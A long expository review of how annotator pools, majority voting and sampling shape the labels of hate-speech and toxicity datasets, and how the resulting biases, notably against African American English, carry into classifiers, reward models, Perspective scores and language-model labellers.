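Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. The two groups held opposite views on some items. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's algorithm and three related methods all recovered the majority group's labels well, but they got more of the minority's labels wrong as the groups disagreed on more items. One of the methods, MACE, also estimates how carefully each annotator works. Its estimates had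 a correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true carefulness, compared with 0.81 for a model that used each annotator's group membership.

The simulation shows the mechanism but not how often it matters, because Ivey and colleagues designed it so that the members of each group agreed with one another. When they trained classifiers on real offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, they found no significant difference between the ways of combining labels, or between combining them and keeping them separate. One would expect this if POPQUORN's demographic groups differ little and most of the disagreement is between individuals.

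### Whose judgments the majority label represents least

A majority label can reflect some annotators' judgements much better than others'. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each annotator's labels agreed with the majority labels on the same texts, for hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority.

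Like a low alpha, a low kappa can come from carelessness as well as from an unusual threshold. Both measures also tend to be low when one label is rare. Disgust was one of 28 emotions annotators could choose, so most texts presumably didn't express it. On the other hand, the figures slightly overstate agreement with the majority label, because each person's own vote helped to decide it.

Only the sentiment data included demographic details. White annotators' agreement with the majority label had an average kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators, a difference that Prabhakaran and colleagues report as significant (p = 0.03). Agreement did not differ significantly between women and men or among political groups, although moderates had the highest average of the political groups and liberals the lowest.

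The racial gap is weak evidence that majority voting suppresses a group's views. Individual kappas had a standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group, so a randomly chosen White annotator would be closer to the majority than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55 percent of the time. The published test also implies 2,390 observations from 1,481 people, so it seems to include some annotators more than once. With one observation per person, a gap of this size would probably not be significant. Judging whether a text is positive or negative is also a different task from judging whether it is hateful. The finding about individuals is stronger, since for some tasks the majority label is a poor summary of what a third of the annotators said.

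### Who is in the pools

Since the pool of annotators sets the standard, a dataset's users need to know who was in it, but builders often don't tell them. Of the 63 abuse datasets in their review, Vidgen and Derczynski found no information about the annotators for 27 and very little for another 24, such as whether they were native speakers. Only 12 came with detailed information, and just four of those were in English. None recorded systematically whether annotators had been targets of online abuse or had seen it.

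The newer review by Wang and colleagues found much the same. The builders of 78 of the 135 datasets (58 percent) reported no demographics. The others usually reported age, gender or language, each recorded for 32 or 33 datasets. They recorded political leanings for three datasets, and experience with the subject, social media or abuse for seven. Builders thus rarely record the kinds of characteristics that predicted ratings in the studies by Sap, Kumar and their colleagues. Wang and colleagues started from the online catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski had set up, so the two reviews overlap and can't show whether reporting has improved.

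In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied change over time across language research in general. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model's answers agreed with the reference answers about as well as two human readers' answers agreed with each other.

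| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Published guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Reporting on annotation improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the field's main association introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump that year and slower improvement afterwards. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech and humour gave annotators' demographics somewhat more often than other papers, but their reporting was not better overall. The true reporting rates may be lower than those found, because the search was more likely to find papers that emphasise human annotation.

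When the source of the annotators is known, it often suggests a skew. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* notes that people who don't speak African American English are over-represented on Mechanical Turk. If they misread the dialect in similar ways, extra votes from the same platform will reinforce the mistake. Vidgen and Derczynski describe another large collection of English tweets whose annotators came from Venezuela, where most people don't speak English. They also suspect that professional moderators apply a high threshold for abuse, because their job is to decide what a platform must remove.

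Dataset builders narrow the pool further when they screen workers. Only people who had completed at least 5,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate of 95 percent could label the tweet dataset with three workers per tweet. Such workers are probably careful, but they also do a great deal of paid online work. The payment rules may have influenced their labels too. Anyone who called a tweet hateful had to highlight the offending words and identify the target, and the researchers rejected work that left this out. "Not hateful" was therefore the quicker and safer answer, which could have made workers more lenient.

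### When a few people do most of the work

A dataset with many labels can come from very few people. In the hate-speech data that Prabhakaran and colleagues used, 18 annotators produced all 86,529 labels on 27,665 posts, about 4,800 labels each. By contrast, the version of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* has 135,556 labels from 8,472 people, about 16 each.

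Small annotator pools are common. In 47 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, every annotator labelled every post, and no pool had more than seven members. Even in large crowdsourced datasets, each post usually has few annotators. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) puts the usual number at three to ten, too few to represent a population. With ten votes, the margin of error on an even split is about ±31 percentage points.

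Chance alone can skew a small pool of annotators. If half of a population is strict and half is lenient, and a dataset builder recruits 18 people from it at random, there is a 24 percent chance that at least two thirds of the recruits will be strict or at least two thirds will be lenient. With 8,472 recruits, the strict share would almost certainly be within two percentage points of half. A large pool therefore helps prevent a few annotators from setting the standard for the whole dataset.

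When a few annotators do much of the labelling, a large pool can behave like a small one. Suppose a pool has 50 strict and 50 lenient annotators, but five of the strict ones supply half of all the labels. Strict annotators then cast about 74 percent of the votes, and a majority of three will flag a borderline post about 66 percent of the time. A report that half of the annotators were strict would be accurate but would hide their larger share of the votes.

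For *COLD* (2022), a Chinese collection of offensive posts, a program proposed a label for each training post and a single annotator checked it. Three annotators labelled each test post, and the majority label was used. The annotators came from a pool of 17, so the label of a borderline training post depended heavily on which of them checked it.

Users of a dataset can discover such problems only if its builders release enough information. If the builders publish only gold labels, users can't tell which posts were disputed. If they also publish the share of annotators who flagged each post, users can apply a different voting rule, but they can't find out whether the same few people cast the deciding votes. For that, they need disaggregated labels with an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Users can also use these labels to run Dawid and Skene's algorithm or to train models that keep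 every annotator's view. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing disaggregated labels and, where builders can do so responsibly, the annotators' demographic details.

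## What classifiers learn from the labels

Training rewards a classifier for reproducing its annotators' habits, whether they are strict about everything or only about one kind of post.

### How a threshold gets into a classifier

The process is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a simple method that several of the studies below use. The classifier has a weight for each word, and the probability $p$ that it gives to the label "offensive" follows from

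$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_k w_k$$

where the sum runs over the words in the post. Training looks for the constant $b$ and the weights $w_k$ that best reproduce the labels. The constant depends mostly on how often the annotators flag posts in general, and the weights depend on which words go with their flags.

Suppose three pools label the same posts. Some of the posts contain "finna", an AAE word for "about to", and these are no worse than the rest. If "finna" is the only word that the classifier considers, it learns the following values:

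| Pool | Flagged without "finna" | Flagged with "finna" | Constant | Weight of "finna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 10% | −2.2 | 0 |
| Strict about everything | 20% | 20% | −1.4 | 0 |
| Strict about the dialect | 10% | 30% | −2.2 | 1.35 |

The second pool's strictness affects only the constant, so a platform can compensate by raising the cutoff, the probability above which it removes a post. No single cutoff corrects for the third pool, because the classifier gives equally harmless posts different probabilities.

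A weight like this can also change whether a post is removed, even when the bias in the labels is moderate. Suppose a mild swear word has a weight of 1.5 and the platform removes posts with a probability above 50 percent. With the third pool's values, a harmless post containing the swear word gets 33 percent and stays up. The same post with "finna" gets 66 percent, and the platform removes it. Neural networks don't keep one weight per word, but they can learn the same associations.

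### The same comments with different annotators

The most direct test is to keep the comments the same and change only who labels them. Binns, Veale and colleagues did this in *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), using 100,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated on five levels from very toxic to very healthy. Women's toxicity scores averaged only 0.043 points lower than men's. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix. For each comment, they drew ten ratings at random from the chosen group, allowing repeats, and averaged them.

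| Classifier trained on | Share of toxic comments found, by men's ratings | Share found, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Changing the training labels made a difference of one percentage point, compared with four for changing the test labels. Even the classifiers trained on women's ratings matched men's judgments better than women's. In the figures Binns and colleagues report, the classifiers missed more comments by women's standard of toxicity than by men's, and wrongly flagged about as many by either standard. Binns and colleagues call the poorer match with women's judgments unfair to women, but the reason they give is that the classifiers wrongly flagged more comments that women found acceptable, which doesn't fit those figures.

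Noise in the women's average ratings could explain the gap. Each comment had ten raters, typically including about three women and five or six men. Drawing ten ratings from three women adds no information beyond their original three, so the women's averages were less reliable and harder to predict. This would also explain why the classifiers trained on the mix of men's and women's ratings, which drew on more people per comment, found more toxic comments on every test set.

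Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, avoided this imbalance. They used the Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and kept only those with at least six annotators from each of the two groups under comparison. This left between 2,547 and 8,478 comments, depending on the characteristic. They trained 20 classifiers per group, drawing six annotators for each comment each time. Their average F1 scores, rearranged here, show whether training on a group's own labels helps to predict that group's judgments:

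| Test labels from | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| Women | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Native English speakers | 81.4 | 76.8 |
| Non-native speakers | 78.6 | 81.8 |
| Under 30 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Over 30 | 87.0 | 83.3 |
| High school or less | 88.5 | 83.9 |
| More than high school | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels did not differ significantly. The differences for language, age and education were significant, and Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that the groups hold different norms. But if each group had its own standard, classifiers trained on a group's labels should have predicted that group's labels best. Instead, one group's labels worked better for both groups. For example, classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on non-native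 speakers' labels did.

Classifiers trained on labels from native speakers or from less educated annotators found more of the attacks without many more false alarms. This suggests that some groups' labels were easier to learn from, either because they contained less noise or because they included more flags. The significance tests provide little evidence that these differences would hold for new comments or new annotators, since all 20 classifiers in a group learned from the same comments and largely the same annotators.

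These differences of up to five points are small compared with the 9 and 23 points between classifiers trained on strict and lenient annotators. Wich and colleagues had sorted those annotators by their labels, and the labels of demographic groups overlap much more. Classifiers trained on labels from different task layouts also did no better on labels from their own layout.

### The 2026 study of education

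For *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education*, Wilms, Stoll and Ziegele (2026) recruited 681 German crowd workers, of whom 197 had low formal education (school up to grade 10), 228 had medium education and 256 had a university degree. Three people from each group labelled each of 13,677 comments from news discussions and local consultations as uncivil or not and, separately, as high quality or not. The groups were about equally strict. By majority vote, the low-education group labelled 13 percent of the comments uncivil, the medium group 11 percent and the high group 12 percent.

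The researchers trained BERT classifiers on each group's majority labels. For comment quality, every classifier scored above 0.9 on its own group's labels and significantly lower on the other groups' labels. The scores above 0.9 are implausibly high, although the gap looks like the pattern of distinct standards that was missing in the 2020 study. In the low-education group, two annotators agreed about a comment's quality only 64.5 percent of the time. At that level of agreement, even a program given the whole group's split on every comment could match the majority of three random members on at most about 86 percent of the comments, because the majority also depends on which three people vote.

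Wilms and colleagues warn that their procedure may have inflated their scores. They trained on 95 percent of the comments, tested on the remaining 5 percent, and repeated this 20 times. That alone would not let a classifier predict random outcomes. It seems more likely that the test labels somehow reached the classifiers, for instance if a model kept what it had learned in earlier rounds. A classifier that had memorised one group's labels would also score best on that group, so the main result is weak evidence that the groups apply different standards.

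The classifiers did worse on incivility. Those trained on the labels of the high-education group, or on a mix of all three groups, had an F1 of 0 because they found no uncivil comments. The training data had so few uncivil comments that a classifier can be right almost nine times out of ten by never flagging anything.

A second analysis doesn't depend on the classifiers. Trained coders had marked features such as insults in 1,540 of the comments, and the researchers calculated how much each feature raised the odds of an "uncivil" label:

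| Feature | Low education | Medium education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Contempt | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Accusation of lying | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Vulgarity | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Vulgarity had no effect among annotators with low education, while insults still tripled the odds. These annotators agreed with each other less, but noisier labels weaken every association, so noise doesn't easily explain the difference. A classifier trained on the high-education group's labels would probably learn to penalise coarse language that the low-education group tolerates. The evidence is less precise than it looks, though, because the regressions have 13,860 observations, exactly nine per comment, and seem to treat repeated copies of the same comment as independent.

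### African American English

The best-known example of bias in the labels carrying over to a classifier's predictions involves dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets, one of 25,000 published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017 and one of 100,000 published by Founta and colleagues in 2018. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had used 60 million tweets and census data to learn the words typical of areas with many Black or White residents. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35).

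The researchers trained a neural network on each collection and ran it on other tweets. They compared AAE with "White-aligned" English, and also compared authors who had reported their own race. The table shows the average probability that the networks gave to each label:

| Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Black authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive", 2017 collection | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
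| "Abusive", 2018 collection | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The probabilities were more than twice as high for AAE tweets as for White-aligned ones, and about 1.5 times as high for Black authors as for White authors. Perspective API had a similar problem in 2018. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent, but gave 95 percent to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE.

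Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the gap in a wider range of data. They trained logistic regression classifiers on five Twitter datasets and applied them to tweets by users whose language was mostly typical of Black or of White Americans:

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
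|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

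Only the "racism" label in the first dataset went more often to White-aligned tweets, and the classifier trained on that dataset applied it to fewer than 0.5 percent of either group's tweets.

### Annotators or sampling?

The way builders collected the tweets could also produce a gap in the predictions, so the gap alone doesn't show that the annotators were biased against AAE. The 2017 collection consists of tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech terms. Some of these terms, such as "yankees", "bird" and "charlie", are usually harmless. Others are swear words or slurs that are common in casual AAE. The AAE tweets in the collection therefore often contained strong language, while many of the others could be about harmless subjects such as baseball. Annotators who treated both dialects alike would still flag a larger share of the AAE tweets, and a classifier could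 learn from their labels that AAE words predict offence.

The false alarms reported by Sap and colleagues fit this explanation. Their network flagged as offensive 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets without the "offensive" label, compared with 9.0 percent of the White-aligned tweets without it. Annotators had not labelled these tweets offensive, so the gap cannot simply reproduce their decisions. The network had generalised from other AAE tweets. Its accuracy on AAE tweets was 94.3 percent. With so many false alarms, that is possible only if at least 88 percent of the AAE test tweets had the "offensive" label. When the label is that common, a classifier can achieve high accuracy by flagging nearly every AAE tweet.

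To allow for differences in vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a keyword. Among tweets with the b-word, the ratio for "offensive" in the 2017 data fell from 2.7 to 1.0. Among tweets with the form of the n-word that ends in -a, it fell to 1.2, and the classifier labelled White-aligned tweets as hate speech slightly more often. The classifier flagged nearly every tweet that contained either word, which left little room for a difference. But the two words can account for only about 3 of the 14 percentage points that separate the groups in total flags, because they appear in at most 4 percent of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.7 percent of the White-aligned ones. The remaining gap must come from other words, which may be other swear words or harmless features of the dialect.

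Comparing different kinds of annotators doesn't show whether they caused the bias either. Activists labelled the second dataset in the table, and the classifier trained on their labels still had a ratio of 2.0 for sexism. Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may share the biases of other annotators. But the tweets came from the same keyword search as those in the first dataset, so the sampling could have caused both ratios. The first dataset is also a poor guide to annotators in general because, as Sap and colleagues note, two users wrote 70 percent of its sexist tweets.

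Both studies estimate dialect with a program that relies on word frequencies, so a swear word that is more common in Black neighbourhoods counts as evidence of AAE and also attracts the "offensive" label. The comparison of authors who reported their own race avoids this problem, which may partly explain its smaller ratio of 1.5. The ratio may also be smaller because many Black authors don't tweet in AAE.

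To isolate the annotators' part, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowd workers, 334 people in total, label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
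| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first group were significant except the effect of dialect on the first question. The tweets were the same, so sampling can't explain the change. What annotators know about the author affects their labels. Unfamiliarity with AAE may not have been the only reason, because the extra instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless when Black people use them. Some workers may have been following that advice, or trying not to seem prejudiced.

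The added information reduced "yes" answers to the second question by 22 to 29 percent. If a classifier's flags on AAE tweets fell by the same proportion and its flags on other tweets did not change, the ratio of 2.1 would fall to about 1.5 or 1.6. By this rough estimate, better-informed annotators would remove around half of the excess. The other half would come from sampling, the dialect program, real differences in how often people swear, or bias that the information did not correct.

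### From stereotypes to errors

Annotators' ideas about the people a post mentions may also affect what a classifier learns. In the three studies in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues looked for traces of social stereotypes in individual labels, majority labels and a classifier's errors. They used two dimensions from social psychology, warmth (how friendly and trustworthy a group seems) and competence.

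In the first study, 857 Americans rated the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. They then judged 56 disputed posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. Participants gave 3 percent more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they had given it on an eight-point scale. Warmth had no significant effect. The effect of competence is small, about a fifth of a post out of seven. The study is correlational, so a third factor, such as a participant's politics, could influence both the ratings and the labels.

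The second study used the majority labels from a larger collection of Gab posts, which 18 trained annotators had labelled for hate speech and which Prabhakaran and colleagues had also used. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence in a language model built from Wikipedia, rather than by asking the annotators. Posts about groups with a more competent image were *less* likely to have a hate label, the reverse of the first study's result. The trained annotators may have been more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or Gab users may have written more hateful posts about those groups. These explanations can't be separated because the second study, unlike the first, did not use the same number of posts about each group.

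For the third study, the researchers repeatedly trained three kinds of classifier on 80 percent of the collection and tested them on the rest. All three wrongly flagged fewer posts about groups seen as warmer or more competent. For the BERT classifier, a one-point increase in perceived competence was associated with 20 percent fewer false alarms. That classifier flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3 percent of those that mentioned "Buddhist". The hateful posts that the classifiers missed showed no consistent pattern.

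BERT had learned stereotypes from other text before it was trained on the labels. The simplest classifier had no such earlier training but still showed the pattern, though more weakly, so at least part of the pattern must come from the labelled collection. It remains unclear whether that part comes from the annotators' decisions or from the mix of posts. There are also far fewer independent observations than the 553,300 predictions, because the same posts appear about 20 times each and the published averages imply only about 66 group names.

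The three studies do not show that annotators' stereotypes lead to classifiers' errors. The first two have opposite results and measure stereotypes in different ways. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did find that annotators disagreed more about posts about the groups for which the classifiers later made more false alarms. This could be because of stereotypes, or because posts about those groups are harder to judge.

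### Models since 2024

Most of these experiments used classifiers that are now outdated, but two studies from 2024 found similar problems in somewhat later tools. Resende, in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools and found bias against AAE expressions in most of them, even after allowing for grammar and meaning. *Who Speaks Matters* reports that four large language models sometimes classified a post differently when it contained signs of the speaker's ethnicity, including dialect, though larger models did so less.

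Developers also use people's ratings to train language models. They first train a reward model to predict which of several answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in AAE than to matching texts in mainstream English. The reward models were also about 4 percent less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the AAE texts. The preference ratings are only one possible source of this bias, because the underlying models had already learned from large amounts of other text.

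*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to repeating the experiment by Binns and colleagues with newer models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to questions related to gender. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, the reverse of the small difference in the Wikipedia data. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and from men. Training on the women's ratings improved toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than training on the men's. Raters of the same gender still disagreed a good deal, with an alpha of 0.38 for both women and men.

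Moderation tools still react strongly to particular words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services with five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured how well five open systems, two of them current models built for moderation, separated harmful posts from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

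Sabadin and colleagues did not test African American English (AAE), and two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq. Both audits show that current systems depend on surface features. They do not show how much of that dependence comes from the annotators, because neither audit changed the annotators while keeping the posts the same.

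## Test sets and automatic judges

The same annotators usually label both the training and test posts, so a classifier can score higher by learning their habits, as happened in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. Developers are unlikely to notice this, and an invented test set shows why.

Of 1,000 posts, 100 are in a dialect that the annotators don't speak. By the standard of the dialect's speakers, a tenth of the dialect posts and a tenth of the others are offensive. The annotators flag all of these, but they also flag 20 of the 90 harmless dialect posts. One classifier copies the annotators and another follows the speakers' standard:

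| | Copies the annotators | Follows the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by the test labels | 100% | 98% |
| Offensive dialect posts found, by the test labels | 100% | 33% |
| Accuracy, by the speakers' standard | 98% | 100% |
| Harmless dialect posts flagged, by the speakers' standard | 22% | 0% |

Developers see only the first two rows. The second classifier does slightly worse overall on the test labels and seems to miss two thirds of the offensive dialect posts. Checking the dialect separately therefore makes the skewed classifier look even better, and a larger test set labelled by the same annotators would only confirm the result. To find the skew, developers need labels from people outside that group of annotators.

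### Scoring against every annotator

A gold label chosen by majority vote also leaves out the minority's answers. If six people out of ten call a comment toxic, a classifier that flags it gets full credit, although four people disagree. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to count every annotator's opinion without counting their slips. They define a person's "primary label" as the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times, with no memory of earlier answers.

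Nobody can observe directly the chance $s$ that a single answer differs from the primary label, but it follows from how often people contradict themselves. Two answers to a yes/no question conflict when exactly one of them differs from the primary label, so the share of conflicting pairs is

$$r=2s(1-s),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

If $v$ is the share of toxic votes on a comment, the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is then

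$$v^*=\frac{v-s}{1-2s}$$

with negative results set to zero.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition. The data include 100,696 repeat ratings. Among comments that 55 to 60 percent of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which makes $s$ about 0.18. A vote of six to four therefore becomes roughly 65 to 35, so most of the disagreement remains. The researchers drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and scored classifiers against all ten:

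| | Majority labels | Every primary label |
|---|---|---|
| Popular competition design: AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Popular competition design: toxic labels found | 82.7% | 49.9% |
| Perfect copy of the majority: AUC | 1 | 0.734 |
| Perfect copy of the majority: toxic labels found | 100% | 49.4% |

The last row means that about half of the "toxic" primary labels are on comments most people consider acceptable. A classifier that always follows the majority will miss those labels.

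Some classifiers could beat the perfect copy on these two measures, although Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. A classifier that flagged everything would find all the toxic labels. One that ranked comments by the share of people who object would have a higher AUC than the perfect copy, which answers only yes or no. The scores can also make disagreement seem more common than it is. They imply that the majority's answer matches roughly nine in ten primary labels, because most comments offend hardly anyone. The figure is 91.1 percent for a standard collection of small photographs, which the researchers chose as a contrast.

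The correction probably leaves some noise. On 577 comments that at least one person had rated three or more times, it brought accuracy only 27 percent closer to the figure based on people's most frequent answers. It also can't detect a bias shared by the whole pool of annotators, since all ten labels for a comment would reflect it.

### Nine classifiers and three political groups

Researchers can also compare classifiers with each other, without gold labels. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments about news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They had trained eight on well-known datasets, including HateXplain, the OffensEval tweets and the 2017 collection by Davidson and others. The ninth was Detoxify, a free classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

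Fleiss's kappa was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the channel. Only 0.03 percent of the comments were flagged by all nine classifiers, while about 17.5 percent were flagged by exactly one. Whether a platform removed a comment in the second group would therefore depend on whether it used the one classifier that flagged it.

Differences between annotators are only one possible cause. The datasets covered different concepts, such as hate speech and aggression, which the researchers merged into "offensive". The share of offensive posts in the training data also ranged from 9 to 83 percent, and a classifier trained on mostly offensive posts tends to flag more posts of every kind.

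For comparison, 753 Americans judged 2,310 of the comments. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. On general political comments, the majority votes of any two of these groups agreed with a kappa between 0.34 and 0.43. The classifiers' majority vote agreed less with each group, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.23.

On comments about guns, agreement between the groups, measured by kappa, fell to about zero, even between Democrats and independents. A partisan split alone doesn't easily explain this, because the groups should still have agreed about crude insults and harmless remarks. If nearly all the gun comments received the same verdict, that alone could make kappa low.

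Participants also guessed what members of the other groups would find offensive, which Weerasooriya and colleagues call vicarious offence. Their figures allow a comparison between these guesses and the guessers' own opinions. The table shows how well each matched what the other group really found offensive in the general comments:

| Who guessed about whom | Kappa of the guesses | Kappa of the guessers' own opinions |
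|---|---|---|
| Democrats about Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans about Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents about Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Independents about Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Democrats about independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans about independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Trying to imagine the other group's reaction hardly helped. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more about what would offend Republicans (0.49) than either group agreed with Republicans. High agreement among annotators therefore doesn't show that they understand the people they are judging for. This matters for datasets such as ModelCitizens, whose out-group annotators had to judge what would be toxic to someone else.

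### Perspective as a yardstick

Since 2017, many researchers have used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, in place of human judges. In a review of the service, Hartmann and colleagues classified 223 papers by how they used it. Perspective was one of the systems tested in 83 papers. The other 140 used it as a measurement tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models.

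Using Perspective for so many purposes recreates the problem of the shared annotator pool on a larger scale. Some researchers labelled their training data with Perspective, then used it to grade the models they had trained. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes scored well because the grading contained the same mistakes. Perspective's good results on seemingly independent toxicity benchmarks were often little evidence of its accuracy, since most of these benchmarks used the same annotation scheme as its training data.

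Toxicity scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained its scoring model, without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored the same texts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark.

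In October 2021 Sap and colleagues tested whose judgments Perspective matched, using the 571 posts from their second study of annotators' attitudes. They split the raters into those above and below average on each attitude and correlated each group's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of women, traditionalists and language purists than with those of men and people low in traditionalism or purism. They also correlated slightly more strongly with White raters' judgments than with Black raters', but this difference was not quite significant.

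This is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect a particular outlook. The difference for racist beliefs was not quite significant either (p = 0.056), and it was one of 80 comparisons. It also concerned ratings of racism, which Perspective is not meant to measure. None of the differences was significant for ratings of how offensive the anti-Black posts were. Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot study.

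Outsiders can't trace such differences to their source, because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. They also won't be able to repeat the measurements once Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so researchers can still study them.

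### Language models as labellers

Language models now do much of the labelling, and in principle one model could imitate many different annotators. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* tests this on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For each of about 136,000 labels, the researchers gave the language model Solar a profile of the annotator, with details such as age, gender, race, religion and politics, and had it label the same post in that role.

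The researchers then compared annotators who had a given characteristic with those who did not, separately for each group that the posts targeted. People's labels differed significantly in 1,200 of 1,950 comparisons (62 percent), but the model's differed in only 122 (6 percent). At the study's 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about 98. The figure for people is probably too high, because the tests treated all of a person's labels as independent.

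For 86 combinations of annotator and target, both the people and the model showed a significant difference. The study scored the direction and strength of each difference from −1 (always judging a post less hateful than others did when labels differed) to +1 (always judging it more hateful). There was almost no correlation between the people's scores and the model's (−0.02). Three other models did no better, although all four were small systems from 2023 or 2024. This is a reason to be cautious about using simulated annotators to produce training data.

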